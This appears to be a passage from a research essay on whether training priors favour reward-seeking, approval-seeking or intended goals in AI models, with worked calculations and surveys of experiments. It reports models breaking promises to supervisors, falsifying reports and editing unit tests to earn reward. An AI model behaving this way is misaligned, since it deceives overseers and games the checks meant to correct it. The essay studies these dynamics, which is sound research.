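A logarithmic time penalty hardly changes this. It adds log2(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits to approval and log2(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits to the intended goal, so the intended goal's 9,000-bit disadvantage shrinks by only log2(100) ≈ 6.6 bits. Approval would lose only if it were more than 2^9,000 times slower than translation. If the penalty also counts the shared world model, at 10^12 operations per answer, the 6.6 bits shrink to about 0.0000014.

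Asking more questions doesn't change the 6.6-bit gap on time, because both read-outs take a fixed time per answer and approval stays 100 times slower. Filan and colleagues explain that the speed prior got its name because, in the long run, only the fastest explanations of the data contribute to its predictions. That would happen here only if one read-out's running time grew faster than the other's.

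A linear penalty needs an exchange rate between bits and operations. If each operation costs w bits, the combined score is

score = description length + w × operations

The read-out with the lowest score wins. The scores here are

- approval: 1,000 + 1,000,000w
- intended: 10,000 + 10,000w

These are equal at w = 9,000 / 990,000 ≈ 0.009 bits per operation. The prior favors approval below that rate and the intended goal above it. We can't avoid choosing a rate by dropping the first term, because running time alone doesn't define a probability distribution over programs, as *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out.

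At the same threshold, the intended read-out stores one extra bit for every 110 operations it avoids. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* considers a similar tradeoff for schemers, which can either store a fact or work it out again each time. It argues that storing the fact probably carries a smaller penalty at most reasonable exchange rates between bits and operations, because working it out means considering several wrong candidates first. But the author calls this intuition vague, and the essay doesn't measure the exchange rate in real training.

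The threshold also depends on whether we penalise the average or the maximum number of operations. Suppose the approval read-out needs a million operations for 1% of questions, and 1,000 for the rest because the rater's opinion is obvious. Its average is then 10,990, which is 990 more than the intended read-out's 10,000. Penalising the maximum leaves the threshold at 0.009 bits per operation, but penalising the average raises it to 9,000 / 990 ≈ 9. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* reports an argument that penalising the average is better at preventing deception, because a limit on the maximum leaves a system spare time on easy inputs. In this example, though, penalising the average helps the approval read-out.

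Developers could avoid the exchange rate by setting a hard limit on computation. Any limit of at least 10,000 but under 1,000,000 operations allows the intended read-out and excludes approval, whatever their description lengths. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* suggests starting with a low limit and raising it in small steps until the system performs well. *Getting up to Speed* expresses doubt that this would work on varied tasks, partly because a single step could let in several kinds of system at once. In this example, raising the limit from 5,000 to 2,000,000 operations would allow both read-outs, and the prior would favor approval because its description is shorter. A hard limit also wouldn't exclude a low-computation approximation of the rater that got the training answers right.

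The circuit prior has a built-in rate of one bit per gate. If we treat operations as gates, approval takes 1,000,000 bits and the intended goal takes 10,000, so the prior favors the intended goal by 990,000 bits. The 10,000 figure is probably too low, because a program can skip the rules for terms that a question doesn't mention, but a circuit needs gates for all of them. Even so, the prior would favor the intended goal even if the circuit for its read-out were almost 100 times larger.

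Operation counts alone don't determine the result under a depth prior. With two-input gates, a million operations that all feed into one answer could take anywhere from 20 to a million sequential steps, and 10,000 operations could take from 14 to 10,000. If both read-outs are chains, the prior favors the intended goal by 990,000 bits, but if only the translation is a chain and the other read-out takes the minimum 20 steps, the prior disfavors the intended goal by 9,980 bits.

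### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose the world model already contains usable concepts of what the rater will believe and what is true of the cables. Each read-out then needs only a pointer, say 20 bits for approval, 23 for reward and 25 for the intended goal. The intended goal is now only 5 bits longer than approval, so even the 6.6-bit advantage it gets from the logarithmic penalty puts it ahead by 1.6 bits, or about 3 to 1. Under a linear penalty, the threshold falls to 5 / 990,000, or about 0.000005 bits per operation.

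But a 5-bit gap is hard to establish. Carlsmith points out in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* that how complex "honesty" or "reward" seems to us is weak evidence of how hard it is to turn either concept into a goal.

The win under the logarithmic penalty is also fragile. It disappears if the two read-outs share more than about 22,000 operations, because approval is then less than 32 (2^5) times slower overall. Any realistic world model takes far more operations than that.

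A very large predictor makes approval more likely. If translation takes 10^8 operations, approval is both shorter and 100 times faster, so it is favored at every exchange rate between length and speed. Christiano and colleagues show how this could happen in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, while the people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects that move or stay still.

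To report whether an object is present, the translator has to match every cell in its pattern, and an object that covers 100 blocks has 10^8 cells. The human simulator only reasons about the counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that the counts become coarser as objects get larger, so the simulator's work grows more slowly than the translator's. The translator's description also grows with the pattern, so keeping it at 10,000 bits favors the intended goal.

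Changing the grader can make the reward read-out rank first. Suppose software marks an answer as right if it matches the verdict on the report's first page, and that verdict is always correct in training. All three read-outs still fit the data, but the reward read-out now needs perhaps 2,000 operations to find the verdict. If its description stays at 1,200 bits, it ranks above approval once the penalty per operation exceeds 200 / 998,000 ≈ 0.0002 bits. It is also shorter and faster than the intended read-out, so it ranks above the intended goal under any mixture of length and running time.

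Volume could favour the intended goal for a different reason, which is that its weights may tolerate more noise. If a network stored both read-outs as compactly as their shortest programs, approval would fix 1,000 bits of the weights and the intended goal 10,000. Real networks may need extra precision. Suppose each read-out uses 2,000 weights. Small errors can build up over the million operations of simulating a rater, so let approval need 8 extra bits of precision per weight. The translator can compare several clues about the same cable, so let it need only 3. The fixed bits are then

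- approval: 1,000 + 2,000 × 8 = 17,000
- intended: 10,000 + 2,000 × 3 = 16,000

The intended goal is favored by 1,000 bits, although its program is ten times longer. It would tie with approval if it required 9,000 fewer bits of extra precision, or 4.5 fewer per weight. For that, each weight must be able to vary over a range about 23 times as wide as in the approval read-out.

Noise tolerance can reduce the number of fixed bits only so far. If 5,000 fixed bits were enough to make a network compute the intended function, those bits and a description of the network would together be a short program for it. The number of fixed bits therefore can't fall far below the function's description length. For the intended goal to win, approval has to use at least 9,000 bits of extra precision, give or take the length of the network's description.

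Such a difference would be tiny compared with the volume of a whole model. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for the small language model Pythia 31M works out to about 39 bits per weight. At that rate, 9,000 bits corresponds to about 230 of the model's 31 million weights.

### Setting the gap against data

We can weigh labels against a prior by adding the bits that describe the read-out to the bits needed to encode the labels given the read-out. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) studies a way to measure this total for a trained network. A sender encodes each label using a model trained only on the earlier labels. The full message is longer than it would be if the final model encoded every label, and the paper proves that this excess can serve as an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. This description length is relative to the networks the training algorithm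 tends to produce, so it could differ from the length of a Python program.

Each label corrected by an engineer counts 10 bits against approval, so 900 corrections cancel its 9,000-bit advantage. A logarithmic time penalty lowers the number of corrections needed by less than one. A linear penalty of 0.005 bits per operation reduces approval's advantage by 4,950 bits to 4,050, so 405 corrections are enough.

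Those labels don't count against a read-out that predicts the engineer. If this read-out takes 2,000 bits, it overtakes the original approval read-out after 100 corrections and stays 8,000 bits ahead of the intended one, however many more corrections the engineer makes. If predicting the engineer takes 5,000,000 operations, 4,990,000 more than the intended read-out, a linear penalty above 8,000 / 4,990,000 ≈ 0.0016 bits per operation would put the intended read-out ahead.

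The table gives the winner for each combination of prior and assumption. The last column adds 1,000 corrected labels and includes the read-out that predicts the engineer. There, the reward read-out also has to predict the engineer, so it takes 2,200 bits and 5,001,000 operations. In the volume row, the extra precision stays at 6,000 bits for the intended goal and 16,000 for every other read-out.

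| Prior | Original figures | Pointer gap of 5 bits | Translation takes 10^8 operations | First-page grader | 1,000 corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | approval | approval | approval | approval | approval (engineer's) |
| Logarithmic time, read-out only | approval | intended | approval | approval | approval (engineer's) |
| Logarithmic time, with 10^12 shared operations | approval | approval | approval | approval | approval (engineer's) |
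| Linear time, 0.001 bits per operation | approval | intended | approval | reward | approval (engineer's) |
| Linear time, 0.1 bits per operation | intended | intended | approval | reward | intended |
| One bit per gate | intended | intended | approval | reward | intended |
| Volume, with extra precision | intended | intended | intended | intended | intended |

The volume row is the same in every column because no column changes its assumption about extra precision. If all the read-outs needed the same extra precision, the volume row would match the description-length row.

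### Mistakes that change the winner

The easiest mistake to make is mixing up the units of the speed penalty. At 0.1 bits per operation, the intended goal wins by 90,000 bits. On a computer that does a billion operations per second, approval takes one millisecond per answer. If the penalty is instead 0.1 bits per millisecond, approval wins by almost exactly 9,000 bits. A speed penalty of "weight 0.1" therefore doesn't specify a prior unless the unit is given.

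The pseudocode in Christiano and colleagues' report uses the same coefficient, 0.1, for penalties in different units, such as running time and the squared size of the weights. This is harmless when they compare reporters using one penalty at a time, because they assume the reporters fit the data equally well, so any positive coefficient gives the same winner. Combining the two penalties at 0.1 each would set an arbitrary trade-off between them.

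The threshold also depends on how often the prior penalizes each operation. A system needs only one description but performs the operations for every answer. If the penalty adds up over 1,000 answers, the threshold falls from 0.009 to 0.000009 bits per operation.

Another mistake is to count part of the world model twice. Suppose the world model includes a million-bit model of the rater. Adding those bits to the approval read-out gives it 1,001,000 bits, and the intended goal appears shorter by 991,000 bits. That would be correct only if the read-out needed its own model of the rater. Christiano and colleagues give their human simulator its own model because that case requires fewer assumptions, but they say that a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people.

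The opposite mistake is to leave out the shared world model when the penalty is logarithmic. With a 5-bit pointer gap, the intended goal wins because that model is included. Under a circuit prior, it is a mistake to add description length to the number of gates, which already reflects it. Doing so would add 1,000 bits to approval and 10,000 to the intended goal, which doesn't change the winner here but could in a closer case.

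Comparing a class of goals with a single goal can also reverse the result. The 10,000 bits describe one intended read-out, but other versions might be just as honest and word their answers differently. It would take 2^9,000 versions of 10,000 bits each to match the prior probability of a single 1,000-bit approval read-out. Only 2^10,000 strings are 10,000 bits long, so one in every 2^1,000 would have to be an honest read-out. If the gap were 5 bits instead of 9,000, 32 versions would be enough.

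A large class of read-outs can therefore be probable even if each one has a long description. A fair comparison either adds up the weights of all versions of each goal or uses only the shortest version of each.

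## Testing which prior real training follows

The favored goal in the bridge example depended on figures that nobody has measured, such as how many bits of description length one operation is worth. Researchers can't read these figures off a trained network, but they can train the same system many times, changing one condition, and see which goal becomes more common.

### Designing the experiment

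Suppose the summary-writing assistant is again trained on data that all three goals fit equally well. Each held-out report mentions a failed cable in an appendix that the rater won't read, and the bug rewards summaries under fifty words. An approval-seeking assistant writes a full-length summary saying that the bridge passed. An assistant with the intended goal writes a full-length warning about the failed cable, and a reward-seeking one keeps its summary under fifty words.

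The assistant's summary reveals little about its goal unless the assistant knows about the cable, the rater's habits and the bug. An assistant that writes "passed" may have missed the table. The researchers should therefore use separate tests to ask it what the appendix lists, what the rater will believe and how the software stores marks.

These experiments also need many training runs. Testing one assistant on a thousand held-out reports measures its behaviour precisely, but that assistant is only one draw from the distribution that training follows. With 20 runs in each condition, a change from 10 approval-seeking assistants to 16 is about two standard errors. This change moves the odds of approval-seeking from 1:1 to 4:1, a shift of 2 bits, so an experiment of this size would probably miss anything much smaller.

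The priors make different predictions about what happens when one factor changes:

| Change | If description length decides | If computation decides | If volume decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network | no change | no change | little change if the extra weights are spare |
| More layers | no change | more runs reach the goal that needs more serial steps, until both fit easily | favours the goal that can use the layers in more ways |
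| Stronger weight decay | favours the shorter program, if short programs need smaller weights | no clear prediction | favours the goal that works with smaller weights |
| Higher price for each token of reasoning | no change | favours the goal that needs less written reasoning | no change, apart from the effect on reward |
| Different starting model | changes only if the world model does | changes only if the world model does | favours whichever goal is common near the starting weights |

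These predictions assume that nothing else changes, but extra layers may also help the assistant understand reports. That is another reason to test its knowledge separately.

To find out why training produces one goal rather than the other, researchers could also use labels that separate the two goals to train one assistant to seek approval and another to have the intended goal. They could then remove those labels and continue training both assistants on data where the two goals score equally. If the approval-seeking assistant kept its behaviour for 10,000 further steps while the other lost its behaviour after 500, training would favour approval even though the scores don't. Comparing the size of the two assistants' weights, and how much random noise each set tolerates, would help to explain the difference.

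### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model should behave differently if its beliefs about what its grader rewards change. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this using pairs of equally valid coding styles, such as building a list in Python with an explicit loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and another copy to believe the reverse.

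To instil these beliefs, the researchers had a language model write articles, memos, textbooks and other documents that treat the invented preferences as fact, then trained each copy to predict the text. They used about 4,600 documents for each preference of each party. They tried to exclude descriptions of AI systems following the preferences, because a model might imitate that behaviour without caring about the grader.

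Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but capable models can recognise a test. In one hand-picked transcript, a model decides to side with users because it expects graders to reward that choice. Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can reason about its grader and then ignore what the grader wants.

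The two parties have to disagree because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions. If the documents state that users want loops, a model that switches to comprehensions can't be doing so because it thinks users want them.

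The measure compares how often the two copies use a style f:

gap = logit R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

R is the share of answers in style f, and logit R is the base-2 logarithm of the odds, R / (1 − R). If the first copy writes comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 50%, the odds are 4:1 and 1:1, so the gap is 2 bits in the grader's favour.

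The researchers first tried the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on average. The unmodified model already favored the grader, and the researchers think the extra training was too weak to reverse this.

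They then tested four checkpoints, from early to late, of an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, 144 in all, to cover every combination of three coding styles, six pairings of the grader, users, leadership and European law, and two directions for each pairing. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps among those three parties changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less consistent on some others.

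A further test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds | Gap in bits |
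|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 | 6.1 |

The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a task that gives the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports. These bits measure how much a belief about the grader changes one behaviour, so they don't give the odds that the model has a reward-seeking goal.

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so most of the gap comes from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty and mostly stopped breaking its promise. We would still expect this from a reward-seeker, and it means that good behaviour in this test depended heavily on a belief about grading.

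### Prior or training data?

The trend in o3 doesn't fit a simple picture in which all the goals match the data and training draws one of them from a fixed prior, because more training would then leave the odds of each goal unchanged. Either the training cases favoured reward-seeking, or learning itself moved the model towards it.

The first explanation clearly applies to two models that Redwood Research trained on coding tasks. Both models learned to edit the unit tests that were supposed to check their code, and they earned reward for any accepted solution, however they got it. Højmark and colleagues found that the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Because the reward departed from what the designers wanted, these increases can be explained without a prior that favours reward-seeking.

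This may also apply to ordinary training runs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was evidently helping the model score well. Testing this for o3 would require a list of training cases where the score and the designers' wishes differed, which OpenAI hasn't published.

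The experiment also barely tests approval, because its "users" are developers who use coding assistants and don't rate the model's work during training. A test of approval would need documents in which human raters believe one answer is right while the software records a higher score for another. The method can't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake, either.

The researchers considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, but neither explained the trend adequately. Differences in how believable the documents were could bias the gap at any one checkpoint, but they can't easily explain why it grew. The larger weakness is that all four checkpoints come from one run of one model family, so they count as a single sample against a standard of 20 runs per condition. They were also tested mostly on short tasks.

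*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not reproduce the effect. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking. It is hard to tell how strong the evidence is, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just reflect a poor setup.

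### When a hint often matches the answer

When two cues match in the training data, a model may learn either one. One image classifier, for example, learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of looking for signs of pneumonia. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) set up a similar choice for a language model in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and controlled how often the cues agreed.

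They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with an answer suggested by "another person". The reward depended only on whether the model chose the correct option. In different runs the suggestion was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control condition had no suggestions. Each condition had three runs of 1,600 questions.

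To measure how much the model relied on the hint, the researchers showed it 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. They recorded how much more often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint pointed to that option. A model that always does the arithmetic scores zero, no matter how many mistakes it makes.

They tracked this score with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. When a given output always gets the same trait score s, the equation is

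change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where ω is an output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs mention the grader, and one step makes each of these 1.1 times as likely. The rest must become 0.975 times as likely for the total to stay at 1, so the share that mentions the grader rises to 22%. The odds have moved by log2(1.1 / 0.975) ≈ 0.17 bits. If the ratio stayed the same, about 57 steps would cancel a 10-bit disadvantage in the prior.

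In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, a trait that never affected the reward still spread when rewarded actions tended to have it, and declined when unrewarded actions did. If no action had the trait, it couldn't spread. In the arithmetic experiment, the equation's estimates closely followed the measured change in how much wrong hints swayed the model.

That agreement shows only that the researchers sampled enough outputs, because the equation holds for any update and they calculated ω by comparing the model before and after each step. It doesn't explain why a step made one kind of output more likely, which a theory of the prior would have to do.

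Copying the hints would also never earn as much reward as doing all the sums correctly, because even hints that were 90% accurate were wrong on about 160 of 1,600 questions. But a model that got only 60% of the sums right would gain reward by copying those hints, and lose reward by copying hints that were right half the time. How well each strategy fits the data therefore depends on what the model can already do.

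Checking a 300-page report is hard, while guessing whether a rater will approve of it after reading the opening pages may be easy. Early in training, an assistant could earn better marks by guessing than by checking, even if the rater is nearly always right. Two goals that earn equal marks once the assistant has mastered the task may earn very different marks while it is still learning, and a habit of guessing could persist after it stops helping.

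### More varied training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to express arguments about which traits spread as measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One hypothesis about these pressures, drawn from an earlier toy model called *Physics of RL*, is that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

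With a fixed amount of compute, a model trained in more environments gets less practice in each. If a developer has enough compute for 100,000 training episodes, a model trained in ten environments gets 10,000 episodes to learn the habits that suit each one, while a model trained in 10,000 environments gets only ten. Either model can still use all 100,000 episodes to learn a strategy that works in every environment.

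The toy model separates attempts at a task in which the system reasons about getting reward from those in which it doesn't. Each kind of attempt has its own chance of success, which improves with practice, and what the system learns in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. Reward-seeking can win in a single environment because it succeeds more often from the start or because it improves faster.

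Adding environments has much the same effect as speeding up learning in one. If reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the skills specific to each environment, it eventually dominates, even when the starting model rarely reasons about reward. The number of environments this takes grows roughly as a power of how rare that reasoning was at the start. If the power were 1/2, for illustration, reasoning that was 100 times rarer would require ten times as many environments.

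A description-length prior also favours general strategies in varied training, but it predicts a different curve. Suppose reward-seeking takes R bits to describe once, while local habits take 2 bits per environment. The two descriptions are equally long at R/2 environments. Making reward-seeking 100 times less probable adds log2(100) ≈ 6.6 bits to R, so only three or four more environments are needed to make them equal again. An experiment that varied both the starting rate and the number of environments could distinguish this small increase from a tenfold one, provided the starting rate is a reasonable proxy for the prior.

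A commenter on *Physics of RL* wanted the model to include such a penalty. If one general skill can replace many local ones, training might favor it because the total penalty is smaller. But if the general skill is working out what the grader will reward, and that is useless without the local skill, it adds to the penalty, and training should just improve the local skill.

The intended goal is general too, which limits what we can learn from this prediction. An assistant that works out what its designers want and does it uses one strategy in every environment. Varied environments therefore favour both goals over a collection of habits, and the toy model doesn't compare the two goals. Its author told a commenter that the model isn't meant to separate good behaviour from bad.

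Variety could still favour reward-seeking by bringing in more flawed graders. If 1% of environments have a grader that a model can exploit, a set of ten has about a 10% chance of including one, while a set of 1,000 will have around ten. Reward-seeking's extra advantage then comes from the data rather than the prior. To test the prior, researchers would have to add environments while keeping every grader accurate, then measure the reward-seeking and intended goals separately.

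*Physics of RL* proposes experiments that could be adapted to test which prior real training follows. Researchers would fine-tune a language model so that reasoning about reward helps it in some environments, and vary how often it reasons this way before reinforcement learning starts. They would then train it on one environment at a time and on larger sets, and check whether a lower starting rate is enough with more environments. If they also labelled a third kind of reasoning, about what the designers want, the experiments would test reward against intended values.

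### Path dependence

All this assumes that properties of the finished system, such as its length or volume, determine how likely training is to produce it. The objection is that training makes small changes to an existing system rather than comparing finished ones, so a goal that appears early may persist because nothing in later training selects against it.

The behavioral selection model, which *Physics of RL* builds on, takes some of this into account. In this model, a motivation is a pattern of computation that gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. Several kinds of motivation do equally well by this standard: seeking reward, scheming for a long-term goal, and a patchwork of narrower drives that together earn full reward. Intended motivations do as well only if the reward is accurate. Priors such as simplicity and speed then help determine which motivation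 the AI ends up with.

The path training takes can matter even here. A model with a patchwork of drives may enter a new environment where none of them fits. If it also has some tendency to work out what would earn reward, that tendency can lead it to behavior that does, and training then strengthens the tendency. A model that already had a suitable habit would have earned the reward without that tendency.

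*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a reward can apply only to motivations that a model actually tries out. Suppose an assistant could write the same accurate summary out of concern for the truth or out of a wish to please. The summary earns the same reward either way. If training strengthens the motivation along with the words, it strengthens whichever motivation happened to produce the summary.

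Small early leads can also grow. In *Physics of RL*, each kind of reasoning improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. If an assistant guesses the rater's opinion in 90% of its attempts and checks the facts in 10%, guessing gets nine times as much practice. Guessing may reach a perfect score while checking is still unreliable, and by then the assistant hardly ever checks, even though checking could also have earned full marks eventually. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies how the starting model shapes reinforcement learning, including these rich-get-richer dynamics.

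A prior measured around the pretrained weights would already include some of any early lead that guessing has. But each starting model would then need its own measurement, so the phrase "the prior of neural network training" would be less useful.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows that training runs with the same starting point and data can diverge. Zhong trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times from the same starting weights, on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. The model rated its own answers from 0 to 9, without being given any criteria, and these ratings were its reward. The 60 resulting models all differed somewhat. One talked like a party loyalist, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and one praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10".

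Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project, and the setup makes divergence likely. The model judges its own output, so almost any style can get a nine. Each change to the model also changes the judge, whereas a company's unit tests stay the same as the model learns.

Different endpoints also don't rule out that training follows a prior. If many functions fit the data and have similar prior weights, 60 random draws will give many different functions. The prior can predict how often each function appears without predicting the result of any single run. In the image and text experiments that compared gradient descent with random sampling, training reached different functions at roughly the predicted rates. But those networks started from random weights and learned from fixed labels, so the result may not carry over to a language model that generates its own training examples.

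Developers also change what they train on during a run. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that the effect of training on different objectives in sequence depends on whether the model can tell the environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to use the same circuitry for all of them. It describes three outcomes: general strategies, policies that depend on the environment, and strategies that keep changing. A model could therefore learn to seek approval in conversation and reward in coding, and it would then be a mistake to assume it has a single goal.

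The clearest test of path dependence is to change only the order of the data. Researchers could divide the tied training cases into two halves, one where guessing the rater's opinion is easy and one where checking the facts is easy. Half of the runs would start with the first set and half with the second, and every run would then train on both sets for the same long period. If 80% of runs in one group sought approval and 20% in the other, with the rest having the intended goal, the odds would be 4:1 and 1:4. Changing the order would have shifted the odds by a factor of 16, or 4 bits, which no prior over final functions could account for. If both groups ended at 60%, the differences between individual runs would look like ordinary sampling.
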